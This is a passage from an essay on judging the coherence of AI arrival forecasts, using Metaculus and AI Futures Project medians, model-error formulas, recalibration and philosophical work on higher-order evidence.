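The previous section's limit on repeated swings is stricter for this pattern. It gives a coherent forecaster at most a 1.3% chance of completing even eight swings between 20% and 30%. But the limit applies only to levels chosen in advance, and a critic who searches the records of 100 coherent forecasters for suspicious patterns could easily find one this improbable. Random variation in reported forecasts also adds movement. If each published figure has an independent error of about five points, each revision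 adds 0.005 to the movement on average, and 32 revisions add 0.16.

Very small movement is even harder to interpret. In the commenter's example, there is a 50% chance that no catastrophe happens and the forecaster's credence falls to zero in hundreds of tiny steps, with almost no total movement. A forecaster can also pass the test with a badly mistaken model of AI, as long as she revises her beliefs consistently with that model.

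The test becomes useful when researchers combine many series. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the main version of their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. If each question contributes 0.16 to 0.25, researchers need roughly 12 to 19 questions with known answers, and the arrival of transformative AI can be only one of them.

Changes in median years are harder to check for coherence. The economists prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some coherent person if we don't know how uncertain she was. Medians have a similar problem. If a forecaster gives AI a 49% chance of arriving by 2030 and almost no chance of arriving in the 30 years after that, raising the first figure to 51% would bring her median forward by three decades.

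### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2020, a user called Anthony wrote a question there about when the first "weakly general" AI would be announced, meaning a single system that meets criteria less demanding than those in the site's main AGI question. The table shows the combined forecast at six dates.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Time until median |
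|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 | 2.7 years |
| 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 | 1.6 years |
| 30 October 2025 | – | October 2027 | – | 2.0 years |
| 20 June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 | 2.0 years |
| 26 July 2026 | – | August 2028 | – | 2.1 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | 0.9 years |

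The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 in August 2025, and by July 2026 it had moved 16 months later. With a constant yearly chance of such a system being devised, the median would have moved 11 months later over that period without any news, so the shift doesn't by itself show that the users had become much more sceptical. Between October 2025 and June 2026, when the median was June 2028, it moved later by about as many months as had passed.

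By late October 2026, the median on Metaculus was almost a year earlier than in July, a change that the passage of time cannot explain. Users may have responded to new systems or read the question differently, or the mix of users may have changed. The date by which the forecast gave a 25% chance was also already a month in the past. Perhaps some users thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify, or had not updated their old forecasts.

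The other columns allow a rough version of the movement test. If the probability between the 50% and 75% dates is spread evenly, users gave weakly general AI by June 2030 a chance of about 65% in February 2025, 75% in August 2025 and 63% in June 2026. In October 2026 the chance was somewhat above 75%, and is assumed here to be 78%. On these figures, movement was 0.10² + 0.12² + 0.15², or 0.047, while uncertainty fell by 0.056, from 0.228 to 0.172.

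The two figures are close, but they need to match only on average, and three changes are too few to test whether they do. The forecast also combines the beliefs of a growing group rather than tracking one person's. Metaculus had 1,523 forecasters on the question in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October 2026.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past median forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

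| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
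| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's early changes look larger than they were. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. His medians for those dates, 2070 and 2050, are rough inferences from these two figures. The 20-year shift in his median therefore reflects a rise of ten percentage points in his credence, a movement of 0.01 when the expected total was 0.21.

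Some of the forecasts also concern different events. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI. Part of the apparent change may therefore come from differences in definition.

New evidence explains other changes. Lifland moved his forecast to 2050 in July 2022 after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved it to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. As with the forecaster who joins an AI company, the change could reflect either their better information or social pressure.

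In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median shifted to a date three and a half years later. The passage of time might account for nine months of that shift. He attributed the change mainly to corrections to the group's old model and early results from the AI Futures Model. Fixing a faulty model is neither new evidence about AI nor a new definition. The martingale rule assumes that a forecaster has already drawn every conclusion her evidence supports, so it offers little guidance on when she should discover a mistake.

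Some newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years in that period, from 2028 to December 2030.

In April 2026 both forecasters moved in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons, which differ in kind:

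| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Results for three newly tested systems | New evidence |
| METR's revised set of tasks | Better measurement of old and new systems |
| Shorter estimate of the current doubling time | New evidence, better measurement and further analysis of old data |
| Kokotajlo's required 80% time horizon, cut from three years to one | New judgement about what is enough |

The definition of Automated Coder stayed the same. If the horizon doubles every four months, the cut in Kokotajlo's required horizon accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his median moved. Lifland's median moved at least as far without such a cut, so new data and better measurement probably explain most of the shift.

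Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, but the same system's long time horizon had already made his forecast earlier. He may have counted some of the same evidence twice, or he may have learned that AI is more useful at a given horizon than he had thought, which would be a good reason to lower the requirement. In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

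Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, although uneventful years tend to push a median later. This suggests he was adjusting too slowly. The evidence is weak, because he reported few medians and the same surprises may have caused several of the changes. His median has moved in both directions since April 2025.

Adding more forecasters would help less than one might expect. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus median for a more demanding kind of AGI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to early 2023. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These forecasters were all watching the same systems improve, so their forecasts may have moved together because of one large surprise. Augenblick and Rabin allowed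 for this problem by grouping forecasts about the same event.

The published medians are therefore consistent with coherent beliefs, but also with considerable overreaction or underreaction. Forecasters could make their records much more informative by regularly publishing how likely they think AGI is to arrive by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040, using the same definition of AGI each time.

### Forecasts by language models

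*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that language models now forecast better than the general public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by May 2026 standard models were approaching the accuracy of the combined Metaculus forecast but remained far behind top professional forecasters.

Models can also violate the martingale condition. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. It got no outside information, so the average probability it gave each option should have stayed the same, but the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers first supplied five answers that the model had produced independently.

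A 2024 study by Falck and colleagues found similar failures on artificial tasks. Neither result shows how the best forecasting systems respond to news, since repeating an answer is a different task. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes more direct tests for AI agents that gather evidence in stages, including the movement test and a check of whether an agent's current belief predicts its next change. An agent is becoming entrenched if its high credences tend to rise further and its low ones to fall further. It has been overreacting if they tend to move back towards the middle. Researchers can give an AI system hundreds of questions that resolve within months, so they could test its coherence much sooner than that of a person who forecasts only the arrival of AGI.

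## How far the chance of being wrong should lower confidence

A forecaster can revise her beliefs coherently for years and still rely on a mistaken model. Knowing this, she might lower her stated confidence, widen her range of dates or leave her forecast unchanged. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and on what she would believe without it.

### A formula for model error

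Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants to know the chance of the catastrophe also has to allow for a flaw that nobody has noticed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would most likely have been flawed.

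The formula also works for less extreme numbers. Suppose that a model gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI before 2040. Maria thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and if it is not, she would put the chance at 20%. This last figure is her fallback. Her overall estimate is:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.8%

Five sixths of that total comes from the fallback. The table shows the results for other models with the same fallback and the same chance of being sound.

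| Model's estimate | Maria's overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 99% | 83% |

Allowing for model error moves every estimate towards the fallback. Very low estimates therefore almost always rise, because nearly any fallback is higher, and very high ones almost always fall. When the chance of a flaw is small, moderate estimates barely change. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a correction doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

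### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing the argument into three parts. The theory behind it must be adequate, meaning good enough for the purpose, the model must apply that theory adequately, and the calculations must be correct. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even though it is not strictly correct. If Maria gives the three parts a 95%, 88% and 96% chance, each assuming that the earlier parts hold, multiplying them gives about an 80% chance that the argument is sound.

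History supplies examples of each kind of failure:

- **Calculation.** In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. They understood the physics but left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15.
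- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactivity, which he did not know about, supplies extra heat, and the Earth is more than 4 billion years old.

Forecasting models for AI fail in similar ways, as the timelines model for *AI 2027* did, so an 80% chance that a new one has no serious flaw may be too high.

Long arguments have more places to fail. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far greater than the estimated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the argument. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as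 evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so finding a flaw does not always make a danger look worse.

A second argument helps more if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two models both give a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each is 80% likely to be sound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, and Maria's estimate falls from 4.8% to 1.8%. But if the second model has a 50% chance of being unsound whenever the first is, the chance that both are unsound is 10%, and her estimate falls only to 2.9%. Many AI forecasts use the same measurements from METR and assume similar growth in computing power, so the higher figure is probably the better guide.

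### Where the fallback comes from

The fallback is usually the hardest number to choose. With a fallback of 5%, Maria's estimate would be 1.8%, and with 50% it would be 10.8%. Lowering the model's own estimate from 1% to 0.1% would only reduce her overall figure from 4.8% to 4.1%. In their discussion of the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong.

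The fallback should be the credence Maria would hold if she learned only that the model had failed. She can estimate it with methods that do not depend on the model, such as a survey or a base rate. For a forecast of dates, she could use Davidson's estimate from the record of ambitious research fields. A survey is less useful if its respondents took their answers from the model she doubts.

Showing that an argument fails does not show that its conclusion is false. If the argument for a 1% risk fails, we can't infer from that whether the risk is 2% or 90%. But Maria may know how the model is likely to fail. If she suspects that it ignores electricity shortages, for example, her fallback forecast should put more probability on late dates.

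Some people worry that the formula would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

When someone can't choose a fallback, they can work backwards from the risk they would accept. If a government would tolerate a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a model that is 80% likely to be sound gives 1%, the fallback must be no higher than 6%, because 0.8% + 0.2 × 6% is 2%. Officials then only have to decide whether 6% is too low. Ord and colleagues applied this method to the collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody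 should assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010) drew a similar distinction for general readers in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, between the confidence an argument gives its conclusion and the confidence a person should have after considering that the argument may be wrong. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning.

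If a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is badly flawed, and that the incumbent would then have a 60% chance of winning, the incumbent's overall chance of winning is about 99.6%. That still looks nearly certain, as the model's own figure did, but the chance of defeat has risen from one in a billion to one in 250, so anyone who offered bets at the model's odds would lose money on average.

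Forecasters sometimes say that they doubt their own models. *The Economist*'s model for the 2020 American presidential election gave Joe Biden about a 96% chance. *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), published the day before the vote, lists reasons for the modellers to doubt their own numbers. Their forecasts for individual states had been poorly calibrated in the past, and other forecasters and betting markets gave Biden a lower chance. The modellers also had doubts about those other forecasts, so it was unclear how far to move towards them. Biden won, but his victory barely helps to decide between a 96% forecast and an 85% one, because it was almost as likely under the second as under the first.

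A forecaster can publish both kinds of confidence. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident in a claim on her own judgment but 60% confident after considering her peers' views. The essay recommends publishing the 80%, because other people can combine it with different opinions without counting anyone twice. If Anna privately reaches 80% and Ben 40%, and each publishes 60% after talking to the other, a reader sees two people who agree and cannot tell that they first disagreed. Readers also need to know which kind of confidence a published number expresses. Lifland showed the difference by publishing both the AI Futures Model's date for Automated Coder and his own adjusted date.

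### Recalibration

Sometimes a forecaster has direct evidence about her own reliability. Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, offers a rule for using it. If Maria says 90%, and learns that claims to which she gives 90% turn out to be true 75% of the time, she should lower her credence to 75%. In symbols:

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

Here q is a claim, n is Maria's credence in it, and z is the objective probability that q is true when she has that credence. Roush derives the rule from the widely accepted principle that a person's credence should match what they think the objective probability is. For example, someone who thinks a coin lands heads 60% of the time should be 60% confident that it will land heads.

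Recalibration can also raise a credence. If the things Maria calls 60% likely happen 80% of the time, she should say 80%. If she learns this and still says 60%, she is being inaccurate, even if she seems modest.

Maria may be unsure how reliable she is. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to this case. If Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that her 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, and a 40% chance that they come true 90% of the time, her corrected credence is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 90%, or 81%.

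A forecaster should avoid correcting for the same weakness twice. When her past 90% forecasts failed, it was presumably partly because the models behind them were wrong. If she recalibrates from 90% to 75% and then applies the formula for model error to the 75%, she counts some of those flaws again. Recalibration is more useful for a familiar method, while the formula is more useful for a new one that has no track record.

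### Ranges that are too narrow

Most people who give ranges make them too narrow. In an experiment that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, people answered factual questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values. About 43% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. Even after people received feedback and an explanation of the problem, 19% fell outside their ranges on new questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, psychologists generally find that people with high confidence tend to be overconfident, though this varies with the person, the circumstances and professional skill.

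A forecaster can widen her ranges to match such a record. In a bell curve, a 98% range extends about 2.3 standard deviations on each side of the middle, and a 57% range extends about 0.8. People whose 98% ranges contain the truth 57% of the time would therefore need to make them nearly three times as wide, if their errors follow a bell curve and are not systematically too high or too low.

It is less clear how much wider a forecast of transformative AI should be, because few long-range AI forecasts have reached their dates. The median of Cotra's 2020 distribution, for example, is still more than two decades away, and many older predictions did not include probabilities. The forecasts whose dates have passed are also a biased sample, because until transformative AI arrives, the only ones that can have been right are those that said it would not arrive by then, however good or bad their reasoning.

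Small samples would be a problem even without this bias. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts are right only 75% of the time still has about a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. A record of ten forecasts, each spanning decades, could therefore easily make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. One-year forecasts supply more cases, but a forecaster's errors over one year may not resemble her errors over twenty.

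### Widening raises both tails

If a forecaster becomes less certain about when transformative AI will arrive but has no reason to move her median, she should consider both early and late arrival more likely. Yet people who doubt a forecast of early arrival often say that it will probably take longer.

Suppose the waiting time for transformative AI has a log-normal distribution with a median of ten years. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the waiting time is 0.5, about two thirds of the probability lies between 6 and 16 years. If it is 1.0, the same share lies between about 4 and 27 years.

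| Arrival | Log standard deviation 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | Below 0.001% | 1% | 12% |
| Within 5 years | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 20 years | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| After 100 years | Below 0.001% | 1% | 12% |

Doubling the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0 triples both the chance that AI arrives within five years and the chance that it takes more than 20. A government might base its emergency planning on the date by which AI has a 5% chance of arriving. That date moves from a little over four years away to about two. Planners should therefore not assume that a less certain forecast means they have more time to prepare.

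The last column shows that a forecaster can widen her forecast too much. A 12% chance within a year is hard to defend if she can see that today's systems still lack important abilities. In *Forecast betting odds* (2020), an exchange about election forecasts, Madeka points out that as a bell curve spreads out without limit, the chance of exceeding any given value approaches 50%. For the waiting time in the table, this would mean a 50% chance that AI arrives almost immediately and a 50% chance that it practically never does. Both are very strong claims, so this is a strange way to express ignorance. A forecaster who knows more about next year than about the next century can widen the late tail more than the early one.

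The model-error formula can raise one tail and lower the other if the fallback has a different median. Suppose Maria gives 80% weight to the narrowest distribution in the table and 20% to a fallback with a median of 40 years and a log standard deviation of 1.0. The chance of arrival within five years falls slightly, from 8% to 7%, while the chance of arrival after 20 years rises from 8% to 22%. This later forecast is justified only if she has a reason to think AI would take longer if her model were wrong. Lifland's concern about a shortage of training data was one such reason.

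### When to stop doubting

If Maria should doubt her model, perhaps she should also doubt her estimate of how reliable the model is, and so on. Suppose that at each stage she gives 80% weight to her latest estimate and 20% weight to a fallback estimate of 20%. Her estimate rises from 1% to 4.8%, then to 7.8% and 10.3%. After ten rounds it is 18%, and the model has almost no influence on it.

Her mistake is counting the same doubt more than once. Her 80% was supposed to cover every way the model might fail, so she needs a new reason to apply another discount. Roush gives a similar answer for recalibration. Once Maria has used the record of her ordinary 90% forecasts to lower a credence from 90% to 75%, she can't use it again to correct the 75%. For that, she would need a record of cases in which she first said 90% and then corrected it to 75%. Each further correction needs a narrower set of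 cases, and most people run out of evidence after one or two.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could be flawed. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

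Admitting fallibility also doesn't mean giving every claim a 50% chance. Roush notes that creationists sometimes argue that their own views deserve equal time because science is fallible. But a scientist who is right 95% of the time is fallible and should still be 95% confident. Raising the estimate for a catastrophe from 1% to 50% would be an enormous change that needs strong evidence of its own. An even split also depends on how someone words the question. If Maria gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s, and the same for the 2040s and the 2050s, her probabilities would add up to 150%.

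### Whether evidence of fallibility must change a belief

Recalibration assumes that learning about one's own mind can be a reason to change one's beliefs about the world. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, many of them think it can rationally affect ordinary beliefs. David Christensen, the philosopher who criticised the betting argument for the reflection principle, is a leading defender of this view.

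Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a junior doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms haven't changed, but the doctor should become less confident until he has checked his reasoning. In a harder case, someone solves a simple logic puzzle: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. She then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get almost all such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall dramatically, even though her answer follows from the premises.

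He thinks that even a perfect reasoner should respond this way, because she could still receive strong but misleading evidence that something had impaired her thinking. The drawback is that she ends up less confident than logic would justify. She also has to set aside her original reasoning while she judges how far to trust it. Otherwise she could argue that her answer is obviously correct, so the drug can't have affected her. Someone the drug had affected would find that argument just as convincing. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that arguments like hers have usually failed does not address that worry by rereading her own argument and finding it persuasive.

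Maria Lasonen-Aarnio disagrees in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013). She starts from a conflict between two plausible rules: people should believe what their evidence supports, and they should give up a belief when they have strong evidence that they reached it by a flawed process. Someone who reasoned correctly but has misleading evidence that they didn't can't follow both.

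A further rule could settle which of the two takes priority, but the believer might also receive evidence that this rule is wrong, or that she is applying it badly. She would then need another rule to deal with that evidence, and so on without end. Lasonen-Aarnio finds it no more satisfactory to declare one rule immune to doubt. She concludes that a belief can remain rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it is irrational. In her view, good reason to believe that a rule is flawed does not by itself require a person to stop following it.

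Other philosophers have defended the view she attacks. Conee argues in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of her supporting arguments relies on an assumption she can't justify. Skipper replies in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* to her argument that there is no satisfactory way to avoid such conflicts.

Her position has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a pilot. The pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying so high that a lack of oxygen could impair her judgement without her knowing. Suppose the pilot still believes she has enough fuel but accepts that her calculation may not support this belief. She must then conclude that if the belief is true, she was lucky. She would do better to land at the nearer airport.

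But the opposing view can give too little credit to good reasoning. Suppose Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under a simple recalibration rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gains nothing from reasoning well. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz propose instead that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports. That seems fairer to Anton, but Ana cannot follow this advice because she does not know that she made the mistake.

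A forecaster is usually in this position too, since she cannot tell by examining her own reasoning whether she is Anton or Ana. Lasonen-Aarnio herself accepts that people who ignore evidence of their own fallibility are unreasonable, and that this is a bad habit for anyone who wants true beliefs. That is reason enough for a forecaster who wants accuracy to recalibrate, whether or not her original belief was rational.

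The dispute matters even less to people who only use a forecast. Suppose a minister knows that a forecaster's 90% claims come true 75% of the time. He should use 75%, even if the forecaster is right to keep saying 90%. He has not worked through the argument, so he has no reasoning of his own to set aside.
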